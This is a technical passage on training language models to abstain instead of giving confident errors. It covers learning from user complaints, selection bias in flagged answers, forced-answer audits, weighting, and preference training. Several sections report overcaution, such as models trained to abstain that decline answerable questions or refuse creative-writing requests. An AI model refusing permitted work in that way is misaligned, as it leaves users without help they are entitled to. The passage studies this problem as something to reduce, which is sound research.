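Liu and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion a year earlier. They took responses that had drawn complaints and used GPT-4o-mini to write two replacements for each, one from the user's request alone and one from the request, the original response and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. It rated the one written using the complaint higher 48% of the time when given the complaint, and 19% of the time when given only the request.

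They then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new responses, with 20,000 conversations in each run. GPT-4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions written by people, and on 500 of the longer and more complex requests in WildBench. Each cell below gives the score after training on responses written without the complaint, then the score after training on responses written with it.

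| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it had scored before any of this training. Choosing conversations that had drawn complaints also gave slightly worse results on WildBench than choosing conversations at random. Liu and colleagues concluded that the feedback was a noisy training signal.

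Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges. They selected cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the revision without it had not, so a judge should always prefer the revision with feedback. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the two revisions without telling it what the fix was. On real conversations, it chose the revision with feedback in only 34% of cases for the large improver and 54% for the small one. On planted errors, it did so in 54.6% and about 81% of cases, respectively.

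The planted errors give stronger evidence than the real cases. The real cases were selected using the same verdicts that agreed so poorly with human checks, so the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the supposedly unrepaired response. But 54.6% on planted errors is still a bad result, especially since the judge could evidently detect those errors when little else differed between the responses, preferring the original to the corrupted one at least 96% of the time. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, such as tone and formatting, and these seem to have interfered with its judgements.

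Judges also did worse on errors they could not have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by the small model, it chose the repaired one 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed feedback to do so.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that automatic judges often prefer responses written without feedback, but they differ on the reason. Some of this preference is reasonable. If a user complains that a pasta recipe isn't vegan, a judge that sees only the original request has no reason to favour a vegan one. Liu and colleagues did not remove such personal complaints, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed more than half of theirs. Part of the 19% result may therefore reflect correct judgements about feedback that should not have been applied to everyone.

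The two studies disagree about training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to extend to training, but they only revised responses and did not train a model on them. Bias in the judge doesn't fully explain the WildBench losses, because Liu and colleagues used the same judge and instructions for MT-Bench, where feedback mostly helped. They suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Neither benchmark tests factual accuracy, so the WildBench losses don't show that feedback is useless against confident errors. Training a model on filtered complaints and testing it on questions with known answers would help settle the matter.

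The evidence supports using complaints to find particular errors and propose corrections, but not as a general measure of quality. The corrections still need checking against something other than the model's own output, because feedback is most valuable when the model couldn't have found the error alone, which is also when it is least able to check the feedback. UNO, for example, has the model predict what users would want changed before training on a group of complaints, and measures how far the prediction is from what they asked for. A large gap could mean that the users have information the model lacks or that they are wrong, and Wang, Su and colleagues argue that a model cannot determine which by itself. When the gap is large, UNO therefore uses the complaints to train a separate critic that suggests revisions, rather than training the model to answer directly from them.

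### Errors the user cannot see

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer. If someone asks for Kalai's birthday and a model wrongly but confidently answers "3 July", nothing in the answer suggests doubt that might prompt them to look it up. They can flag the error only if they already know the date or check it later.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, looked for errors without relying on users to notice them. Annotators read 800 exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M, all from 2023, and found problems in 251 (31.4%). In 85 of these, the response conflicted with the user's request, which users can often see because they know what they asked. In another 157, the response conflicted with facts about the world, which is much harder to notice. The remaining nine responses contradicted themselves. One user asked whether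 an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy it would gain from being lifted to that height. The model said no, although the formulas in its own explanation were identical, and a person who had to ask could easily have accepted that answer.

The problem rate reached 60% for mathematics and number problems. The models are far out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the difference between visible and invisible errors remains. Even annotators trained for the task agreed only moderately about which responses contained errors.

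Users may be less likely to check a polished response. Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 conversations with its Claude models for its *AI Fluency Index*. In conversations that produced something such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in other conversations. One possible reason is that work that looks finished seems to need less checking. But Anthropic notes that people may test an app or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat, which the chat logs wouldn't show.

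A developer can fill part of this gap by sampling ordinary conversations and checking the facts in them, whether or not anyone complained. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two GPT-5 models with their predecessors. It shows that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect and 20.6% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. At the 4.8% rate, a random sample of 10,000 responses would still contain about 480 with a major error, including many that no user had noticed.

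People can't check claims on this scale, so other models do it. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's grader for GPT-5.2 was an AI model with web access. Web access is important because a grader that relies on memory may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is checking. Ren and colleagues found that language models without extra tools were not reliable enough to detect errors in real conversations.

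OpenAI can also make such checks before a release. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last response in each, and labelled the results automatically. The labels covered fabricated facts and "concealed uncertainty", which is close to what makes an error confident. Concealed uncertainty was 10% less common than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but warns that the model that labels this category has lower precision, so more of the responses it marks are false alarms. Human reviewers therefore need to confirm these cases before the developer trains on them. Both users and graders will miss some errors, such as a wrong birthday for a private person.

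### Consent to training on conversations

A developer also needs permission to use the conversations. OpenAI says that the training data for GPT-5.6 includes information that users provide or generate, and that it filters the data to reduce personal information. For the pre-release checks, it used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, as its privacy policy requires. It also removed identifying details from the user-flagged conversations it uses to test factual accuracy.

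Other projects obtained or handled conversations differently. WildChat's users received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs, a more explicit agreement than a setting in an account menu. Anthropic's study of fact-checking used a tool that condenses conversations into general summaries, and its published analysis contains no personally identifiable information. Summaries protect privacy and are suitable for counting behaviours, but correcting an error requires the actual question and answer.

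The user's permission also doesn't amount to consent from other people mentioned in the conversation. If someone corrects a chatbot about a friend's date of birth or a relative's diagnosis, the correction may be exactly what the developer needs, but it is private information about a person who was never asked. The developer could leave out the fact and use the exchange to teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

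## What the logs leave out

Even a developer with permission to use every conversation and enough staff to check every flag would get a distorted view of what the model knows. Users notice some errors much more easily than others, and they also flag some correct answers, so the flagged answers are not a fair sample. When the model abstains, the log contains no answer to check and no evidence of whether the model would have been right.

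### Why flagged answers mislead

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers about medieval history and 900 of them are right. Users flag 30% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. The developer receives 39 flags, 30 for errors and 9 for correct answers, so 77% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all the answers.

At an error penalty of 3, the model should answer these questions, but a developer who estimated its accuracy from the flagged answers would get 23% and train it to abstain. Removing the nine mistaken flags doesn't help, because every remaining flagged answer is wrong.

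Flag rates also vary between topics. If users flag 30% of wrong programming answers, because the code fails when they run it, but only 3% of wrong medical answers, then 100 errors of each kind produce 30 programming flags and 3 medical flags. The model then looks ten times safer on medicine than on programming, even though it made the same number of errors on both.

A developer who knew the flag rates could estimate the true counts by dividing by them. In the history example, 30 flagged errors divided by 0.3 gives 100 errors, and 9 flagged correct answers divided by 0.01 gives 900 correct answers. But the log doesn't contain those rates. The same 39 flags would have arrived if the model had been right only half the time and users had flagged 6% of the 500 wrong answers and 1.8% of the 500 right ones. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe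 the general problem as two equations with three unknowns: the model's quality, the rate at which users react to good responses, and the rate at which they react to bad ones.

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 10,000 responses that GPT-4 had already scored. Within some topics, the simulated users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating if the response was bad than if it was good. About 62% of the responses were good, but the estimate from the ratings alone was 26%. Adjusting for how often users left ratings in each topic raised the estimate only to 38%, because unhappy users were still over-represented within the topics. Adding assumptions about how often people rate good and bad responses raised it to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Those assumptions were close to the simulation's settings, and the simulated users never mistook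 a good response for a bad one, but a real developer can't count on either advantage.

It is safer to check some unflagged answers as well. In the history example, the developer could check all 39 flagged answers and a random tenth of the other 961. Those 96 or so answers should include about 7 errors, each of which stands for ten, so the estimate is 30 + 70 = 100 errors. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, because each checked case counts as one divided by its probability of selection:

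estimated number of errors = Σ eᵢ / pᵢ

The sum runs over the checked answers, eᵢ is 1 if answer i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and pᵢ is the probability that the developer would check that answer. The probabilities can differ from answer to answer, provided the developer knows them and none is zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests of factual accuracy on user-flagged conversations and on a second set of prompts, which represents ordinary ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second set leaves out conversations with few facts, but it does not depend on a user having noticed an error.

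### Forcing answers where the model abstained

Suppose the model answers 800 of 1,000 questions, gets 720 right and abstains on the other 200. If it had answered everything, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% (all 200 wrong) to 92% (all 200 right). Narrowing this range from the log requires further assumptions.

The developer can narrow it with an audit. They pick 20 of the 200 abstentions at random and rerun the model offline on the same material, telling it to give its best answer. Reviewers then check these forced answers, which users never see because many are likely to be wrong. If 12 of the 20 are right, each represents ten of the 200 abstentions, so the model would have answered an estimated 120 of them correctly, or 60%.

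That estimate is too rough to use. Its 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%, which includes the answer threshold of 75% at λ = 3. At the bottom of the interval, answering would lose 1.56 points per question, and at the top it would gain 0.24. The table shows how the interval shrinks with larger samples if the share of right answers stays at 60%. The calculation is for 200 abstentions that are part of a continuing stream of similar questions.

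| Forced answers | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

Fifty forced answers would be just enough to show that this group is below the threshold. If the true figure were 70%, the developer would need more than 300, which is more than the log contains. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many answers.

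The 60% is also an average, which could come from 100 questions on which the model has a 95% chance of being right and 100 on which it has a 25% chance. In that case, the model should answer the first 100, even though abstaining on all 200 is better than answering them all. To find such a group, the developer has to divide the abstentions by topic or reported confidence and sample each part separately.

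Most of the cost comes from checking the answers. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that generating text is cheap and grading it well is expensive. A developer could therefore make the model answer all 200 questions, have an automatic grader mark every answer, and ask people to check a random 20. Suppose the grader marks 70% of the 200 as right, and the reviewers find that it marked two wrong answers in their 20 as right. Subtracting that 10-point error gives 60% again, with a margin of about 13 points either way instead of 21. That margin is itself uncertain because it is based on only two disagreements.

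*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) combines predictions and weighted corrections in a related way to compare systems that sometimes withhold their answers. In a simulation with the most flexible prediction models, the combined method's 95% intervals missed the true difference 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on the predictions alone missed it 91% of the time, which is a strong argument for keeping some human checks.

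Some published experiments amount to forced-answer audits. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports on models trained with different error penalties (λ). On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the model trained at λ = 0 correctly answered a third of the problems that the λ = 1 model had declined and 75.2% of those that the λ = 10 model had declined. Declining was still the better choice for the second group as a whole, because at λ = 10 a model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above about 0.91. The comparison is imperfect because a differently trained model supplied the answers.

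The abstentions in *DeclineCraft* (2026) look much less well chosen. The paper tested two small models trained to abstain when the documents supplied with a question don't support an answer. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions. Its baseline, which lacked that training, got 43.2% of those questions right, compared with 49.1% of all the answerable questions. For the larger model, the figures were 52.4% and 57.9%. The declined questions were only slightly harder than average, although the models' training was designed for different tasks from the one tested.

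The wording used to force an answer can affect the result. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one, so every abstention has a matching forced answer. But the second prompt also included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, so the prompts differed in more than the option to abstain. A correct forced answer also doesn't prove that the model knew it, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Repeating the question with the options in a different order would help to identify lucky guesses.

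### Three theories of missing outcomes

Courts and lenders have a similar problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) considers judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. The court finds out whether released defendants return for trial, but not whether detained defendants would have. A chatbot answering a question is like a judge releasing a defendant, and abstaining is like detaining one.

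*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. Where a proposed AI system was stricter than the loan officers, the company could check whether the borrowers had repaid. Where the system was more lenient, the company had no repayment record because no loan had been made. By the same reasoning, an old log can help evaluate a retrained model that declines more questions, as long as its remaining answers stay the same. It can't show whether a model that declines fewer questions answers the extra ones correctly.

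*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally states two conditions that are usually needed to estimate the missing outcomes exactly. The recorded information must account for any link between the decision and the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of producing an outcome. The first condition can fail in court, where a judge may react to a defendant's manner, which no file records. A chatbot's developer can meet it more easily, because the log can store everything the model received.

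The other condition is harder to meet. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it rarely holds, because people reject some cases every time. Similarly, a model that always declines to give private people's birthdays leaves no birthday answers to learn from. Choe and colleagues show that nothing in the record limits how badly a system might do on questions it never answers. A developer can get around this by rerunning the model on old questions and forcing it to answer, whereas a court can't go back and release someone.

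*Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) studies a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out whether an item was good only after accepting it. A learner that rejects every green apple never finds out whether green apples are good. Similarly, a model retrained only on its graded answers gets no evidence that it was wrong to abstain, so a mistaken habit of abstaining can last indefinitely.

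The remedy is to taste an apple occasionally even when it looks bad. In a later paper also called *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give the original guarantee. Take a learner that hears the truth every time and makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. A randomised version that hears the truth only after accepting makes, on average over T rounds, at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

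mistakes. If M₊ and M₋ are both 4, the fully informed learner makes at most 8 mistakes, while the limit for the other is 404 over 10,000 rounds and 4,004 over a million. As a share of all rounds, the limit falls from about 4% to 0.4%. This suggests that audits can become less frequent over time but should not stop.

The guarantee carries over to chatbots only loosely. It assumes a fixed rule for which apples are good, whereas retraining changes which questions the model can answer. It also assumes that tasting an apple shows whether it is good, but a user given a wrong birthday may never find out. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that chooses which item to consider next from a fixed set. That is closer to an audit, in which the developer chooses among logged abstentions.

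A third body of theory covers learning from logged decisions, which Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, developed as a way to train a new system on the records of an old one. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, list what each record must contain: the situation x, the action y, the probability p with which the old system chose that action, and the feedback r. The estimated average score of a new system is then

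(1/n) · Σ rᵢ · π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

where n is the number of records and π(y|x) is the new system's probability of taking the same action. If the old system chose an action 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 50% of the time, its feedback counts five times. Large weights make the estimate erratic. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) describes the usual remedy, which is to cap them, though capping introduces some bias.

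Long text makes the weights extreme. Suppose a response has 200 words and the new model gives each one a probability 3% lower than the old model did. The weight for the whole response is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.002. If each probability is 3% higher, the weight is about 370. According to *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), companies often hide these probabilities from outside users of their models.

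Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's grades as the ground truth. Even when the new system was a copy of the old one, uneven weights reduced the effective sample size to 26% of the actual sample size, when it should have been 100%. After they stabilised the weights, the method picked the better of two systems only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Generating fresh responses and scoring them with a corrected automatic grader picked the better system 94% of the time.

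The weighting is more promising for small choices, such as whether to answer. If repeated runs show that the old model answers a question 20% of the time, each logged answer to it can count as five. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) limited its analysis to such choices, using deployment logs to evaluate which tool and style a health coach chose rather than its full wording. It also estimated each user's chance of leaving a rating and weighted the ratings accordingly. Such estimates can miss some of the reasons people leave ratings, whereas a developer who selects cases at random knows exactly how likely each case was to be selected.

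### What to store

These corrections depend on information that is easy to save at the time and often impossible to recover later.

| Item to store | Use |
|---|---|
| Model version | Rerunning the model that abstained, since its successor may know different things |
| Sampling settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words | Reproducing how often the model answers or abstains on the same question |
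| Full prompt and retrieved documents | Giving the model the same evidence, even if a search would now find something else |
| Reported confidence | Dividing abstentions into groups and auditing more of those near the threshold |
| Chance of being audited | Weighting the results |

The developer should record the chance of an audit for every case, including those that nobody audits. Suppose a model abstains 1,000 times a month in January and February. The developer audits 10% of January's abstentions and finds 60 of 100 forced answers right, then audits only 2% of February's and finds 4 of 20 right. Pooling the audits gives 64 right out of 120, or 53%, which is just high enough to favour answering at λ = 1. But each audited case represents 10 abstentions in January and 50 in February. Weighting the cases accordingly gives 800 right out of 2,000, or 40%, which favours abstaining.

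A developer can audit a larger share of the abstentions where the model's reported confidence was near the threshold, for example half of those and 5% of the rest. The developer should randomly audit some cases from every group, however low the model's confidence, because weighting cannot make up for cases that had no chance of selection. The developer should also generate the forced answers before retiring the model, or keep a copy that can still run.

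## Turning logged cases into training examples

An audit estimates how well a model does on a group of questions. Retraining also needs a *target* for each question, meaning the response the model should learn to give. Confirming that a logged answer was wrong isn't enough to determine the target, because the model might get the same question right nineteen times out of twenty. The developer has to ask the model the question again to find out how often it answers correctly.

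### From a logged error to a target

The procedure has five steps.

1. *Remove duplicates and private data.* If 400 people asked the same question, one copy is enough. All rewordings of a question should go into either the training set or the test set, since otherwise the model could pass the test from memory. For a question about a private person, the developer can substitute an invented name and use the question only to teach abstention.
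2. *Verify the true answer* in a source other than the model, as it stood on the day the user asked.
3. *Sample the current model* 20 times or so, with the same settings as in deployment. The logged answer doesn't count towards the total, because the question is only in the pile because that answer was wrong. For a logged abstention, the samples have to be forced answers, which *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) gets from a second pass over the refused questions.
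4. *Estimate the chance of being right* from the share of correct samples, with a margin of error.
5. *Choose the target*: the right answer, an abstention, a search or a clarifying question.

Suppose a user asked when a town's railway station opened, the model said 1874, and a reviewer found it was 1878. At an error penalty (λ) of 3, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows three results the developer might get from 20 samples.

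| Right out of 20 | 95% interval | Average score for answering | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 75% to 100% | 0.8 | "1878" |
| 14 | 46% to 88% | −0.2 | None yet |
| 1 | 0% to 25% | −2.8 | Search, or "I don't know" if the model has no search tool |

In the first case, the user was unlucky. In the second, the interval includes the threshold. Answering and abstaining differ by only 0.2 points here, so the developer loses little by leaving the question out, which is usually better than drawing hundreds more samples. In the third, the developer should run the 20 samples again with search switched on, because training the model to search only makes sense if searching finds the answer.

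The wrong answers also help in choosing the target. If the model gives nineteen different wrong years, it is probably guessing, and "I don't know" is a natural target. If it gives 1874 all nineteen times, it has probably learned a falsehood, and may show no internal sign of doubt that training could use. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) assigns "I don't know" labels to the questions on which the model's answers are least certain, which tends to exclude learned falsehoods. That probably makes the training data cleaner, but it also omits some of the worst confident errors, which need another remedy, such as search. If the answers split between 1878 and the year a second station opened in the same town, the question was ambiguous, and the target should be a clarifying question or both dates.

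### Why labels go stale

The reviewer's finding that the station opened in 1878 is true for every model, but the training target depends on what each model knows. If the current version gets the date right 1 time in 20 and its successor 19 times in 20, the same logged error calls for "I don't know" in the first model's training data and "1878" in the second's. Reusing the old label would lower the successor's average score on this question by about 0.8 points. If a company instead moves to a smaller, cheaper model that knows less, an old "1878" label could train it to state a fact it doesn't know, which can encourage guessing on other questions. *KARL* (2026) makes the general point that developers have to probe each model separately, so they can't simply transfer abstention labels between models.

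Labels can even become outdated during the training run that uses them. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on questions it already answered well, and then tested it on the rest. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the probability the model gave the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%. Any rise counted, so the model probably should still have abstained on many of these questions. In similar tests on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, the model improved on between 12% and 23% of the questions it had been weak on, depending on the number of fine-tuning examples. Some of that improvement may be chance, since each score came from only ten samples.

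Their remedy is to do this practice run first and discard any weak question on which the model is improving. A developer should also record the model version with every label and repeat the sampling before each retraining. Sampling 10,000 questions 20 times each produces 200,000 short answers per version, but the true answers the reviewers established can be reused unless the facts have changed.

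### R-Tuning and its successors

The procedure derives from a simpler one in *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). *R-Tuning* has a model answer each training question once and compares its answer with the correct one. In the main version, every training example keeps the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. A second version replaces the answers to the missed questions with phrases such as "The answer is unknown".

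With the second version, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 44% of a set of short factual questions and got 87% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same model answered every question and got 67% right. R-Tuning therefore cut wrong answers from 33% to 6% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 67% to 38%. The two models score almost the same at λ = 1. At λ = 3, R-Tuning scores 0.21 points per question, compared with −0.34 for ordinary fine-tuning.

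Some of the replacement phrases were poor targets. One trained model responded that it is impossible to know where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died. He died in Paris, so the response replaced one false statement with another. An abstention should indicate only that the model can't answer the question, leaving open whether someone else can.

Labeling a question from a single answer is also noisy. A question that the model gets right 70% of the time would be labeled "sure" in seven runs out of ten and "unsure" in the other three. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that sampled ten answers to each question and applied the "unsure" label to the half of the questions whose answers disagreed most. It needed no answer key to identify uncertain questions, and it was generally better than the original at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But if the model gave the same false answer all ten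 times, the variant would label the question "sure".

Later work mostly changed how the labels are chosen. Zhu and colleagues compared their own selection with R-Tuning-style labels on MMLU:

| Llama 3 8B | Right | Wrong | Score per 100 questions at λ = 1 | At λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 33.7 | −32.5 |
| R-Tuning-style labels | 63.9% | 21.6% | 42.3 | −0.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues' selection | 53.3% | 9.6% | 43.7 | 24.5 |

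The paper presents its method as a way to stop models refusing too much, but here the model gave about ten fewer right answers per hundred questions than with the older labels. The improvement came from fewer errors, and it matters much more at the higher penalty.

Another change was to label individual claims instead of whole questions, which suits long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) break each training response into claims, write five questions about each claim, and sample two answers per question from the model. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. A second model then removes the unknown claims from the response, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. On 500 requests for biographies, Wikipedia supported 56% of the model's claims, compared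 with 36% after training on the original responses. But the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and the model refused 252 of the requests. Most of the refusals were for people about whom the model trained on the original responses had invented facts.

### Demonstrations or preference pairs?

Once the developer has a target, a supervised example can introduce a response the model rarely gives, such as "I don't know". Preference pairs can also rank "1874" below an abstention. The railway question yields three pairs: "1878" over "I don't know", "I don't know" over "1874", and "1878" over "1874".

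The pairs rank the responses but don't show how much better one is than another. The right answer ranks above the abstention, and the abstention above the wrong answer, whether the penalty λ is 0.1 or 100, so the developer has to express the penalty through the choice of pairs. If the model's success rate is above the threshold, the two pairs that favour "1878" are appropriate. If it is far below, only the pair that favours "I don't know" over "1874" is appropriate, because preferring "1878" to an abstention would push the model to state a year it doesn't know.

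The ordering rule needs care. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) builds its pairs from answers to legal questions with supporting documents. If the documents contain the answer, an attempt ranks above an abstention, and faithfulness and correctness count only after that. If they don't, the abstention ranks higher. This discourages needless refusals, but it also ranks a wrong attempt at an answerable question above "I don't know", while an error penalty requires the opposite order.

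Direct preference optimisation has a weakness that matters here. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, training tries to reduce

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π and π₀ are the trained and starting models, as before, β controls how strongly the gap counts, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two responses matters. Suppose "I don't know" falls from 10% to 5% while "1874" falls from 40% to 4%. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.62, so training has succeeded by its own measure, although the model now abstains half as often. The missing probability may have gone to "1875". *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) reports that preference training did tend to push down the rejected response more than it improved the chosen one, and adds a supervised loss on the chosen response to counter this.

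Differences in length can also mislead the model. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that the more factual response was usually the shorter one, and that preference training on such pairs could make answers much shorter. It therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Pairs that include "I don't know" can rarely meet that limit. A developer can instead include pairs in which a full, correct answer beats an abstention, so that the shorter response doesn't always win.

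Supervised training and training on preference pairs can compensate for each other's faults. Supervised training alone often leaves models that answer questions about images refusing too often, and *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference pairs to reduce the excess refusals.

### Learning from vaguer complaints

A wrong date is easy to turn into a preference pair, but much of the feedback in a log is vaguer. UNO, a system by Wang, Su and colleagues that learns from logs, is designed for this vaguer feedback. It has the model condense each complaint into rules. For example, when a user asks what a technical term means, the model writes the rule that technical terms need explaining. The model then revises its original response to follow the rules, and the revision and the original become a preference pair. UNO then groups similar pairs.

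UNO then compares the users' rules with the model's own predictions of them, using a small separate model to score the gap from 0 to 1. If a group's average gap is no more than 0.45, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on that group's pairs. It keeps the adapter only if a judge, working from the users' rules, prefers the new responses more than 53% of the time. UNO uses groups that fail either test to train the critic that suggests revisions. Wang, Su and colleagues call the model's inability to tell new knowledge from users' mistakes the *signal-or-noise dilemma*.

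They tested UNO on MemoryBench, in which a simulated user comments on a model's responses and the trained model then answers new requests. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, an open model. They are normalised and comparable only within a column.

| Training | Short request, long response | Short request, short response | Long request, long response | Long request, short response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
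| None | 74.4 | 72.4 | 63.4 | 46.9 |
| Supervised, all pairs | 70.0 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 48.8 |
| Preference, all pairs | 70.4 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 47.1 |
| UNO | 77.1 | 76.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 |

Filtering also helped a second model, phi-4. UNO improved all four of its scores, and four of UNO's eight gains over the untrained models were statistically significant. Training on everything in the log is risky, since preference training on all the pairs cut phi-4's score on long requests with short responses from 46.5 to 32.6.

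Wang, Su and colleagues found that the judge's check after training could reliably filter out the failed groups by itself, so the gap measurement didn't directly affect final performance. It did save computation, avoiding more than half of the preference training on three of the four tasks and none on the other. These figures are based on only twelve groups of pairs.

MemoryBench's combined scores also don't measure factual accuracy or abstention separately. When a user supplies a missing birthday, the model could not have predicted it, so the gap should be large and UNO would probably not train on the correction directly. That precaution is sensible but doesn't solve the birthday problem, because UNO is better suited to teaching a model how to answer than to teaching it when to answer.

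### A general habit or a memorised list?

Abstention training is of little use unless it carries over to questions outside the log. Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" because it carried over to tasks outside the training data. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) reports both this result and a contradictory finding that such training generalises poorly across subjects and models.

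Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that both can happen. They trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Before training with R-Tuning-style labels, Llama 3 answered every question and got 40% right. Afterward, it answered 43% of the questions and still got 40% of those right, so it had learned to decline more often but not which questions to decline. Llama 2, an older model, improved from 29% to 37% right on the questions it answered. Fine-tuning itself caused part of Llama 3's problem, since training with no abstention labels nearly halved its right answers on the same test.

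The strongest evidence for a general habit comes from *AbstentionOPSD*, in which Li and Gu (2026) trained models on a single problem that asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. For ten training steps, they moved the model's output towards that of a frozen copy instructed to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. Qwen3-4B's correct abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 47% to 86%, across subjects including history and graduate-level science, which memorising the payphone problem can't explain. The improvement disappeared when they restored the missing rate and trained on the answerable version.

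But a model can identify a missing premise from the question itself, whereas the wording of "When was Adam Kalai born?" doesn't show whether the model knows the date. Before training, Qwen3-4B already identified the missing information in nearly four-fifths of the unanswerable cases, but it still answered in 43% of those. Training reduced this to under 5%. The habit of abstaining spread easily because the model only had to act on what it had already identified. Li and Gu say that a stronger teacher or a search would be needed for factual errors where neither the model nor its instructed copy detects any uncertainty.

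A model can also learn to abstain when it has no reason to. The model that Becker and colleagues trained on rewritten responses refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions. Most of those 30 were requests for creative writing, which didn't depend on any fact the model might not know.

A developer can tell these outcomes apart by testing the model on reworded versions of the logged questions, new questions on the same topics, and questions on unrelated topics. A model that abstains more only on the reworded questions has probably memorised them. If abstentions rise by the same amount on all questions, regardless of how often the model used to answer them correctly, it has learned to refuse in general.

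### Matched questions that the model can answer

To keep the model from refusing too broadly, developers usually pair each abstention example with a similar question that the model can answer. For example, a question about Kalai's birthday might be paired with one about Napoleon's. Without the second question, the model could fit its training data by declining every question about a birthday.

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* tested a small model whose training had raised its correct abstentions from 36% to 89%. The model attempted only 44% of the answerable questions, while every configuration without such training attempted at least 79%.

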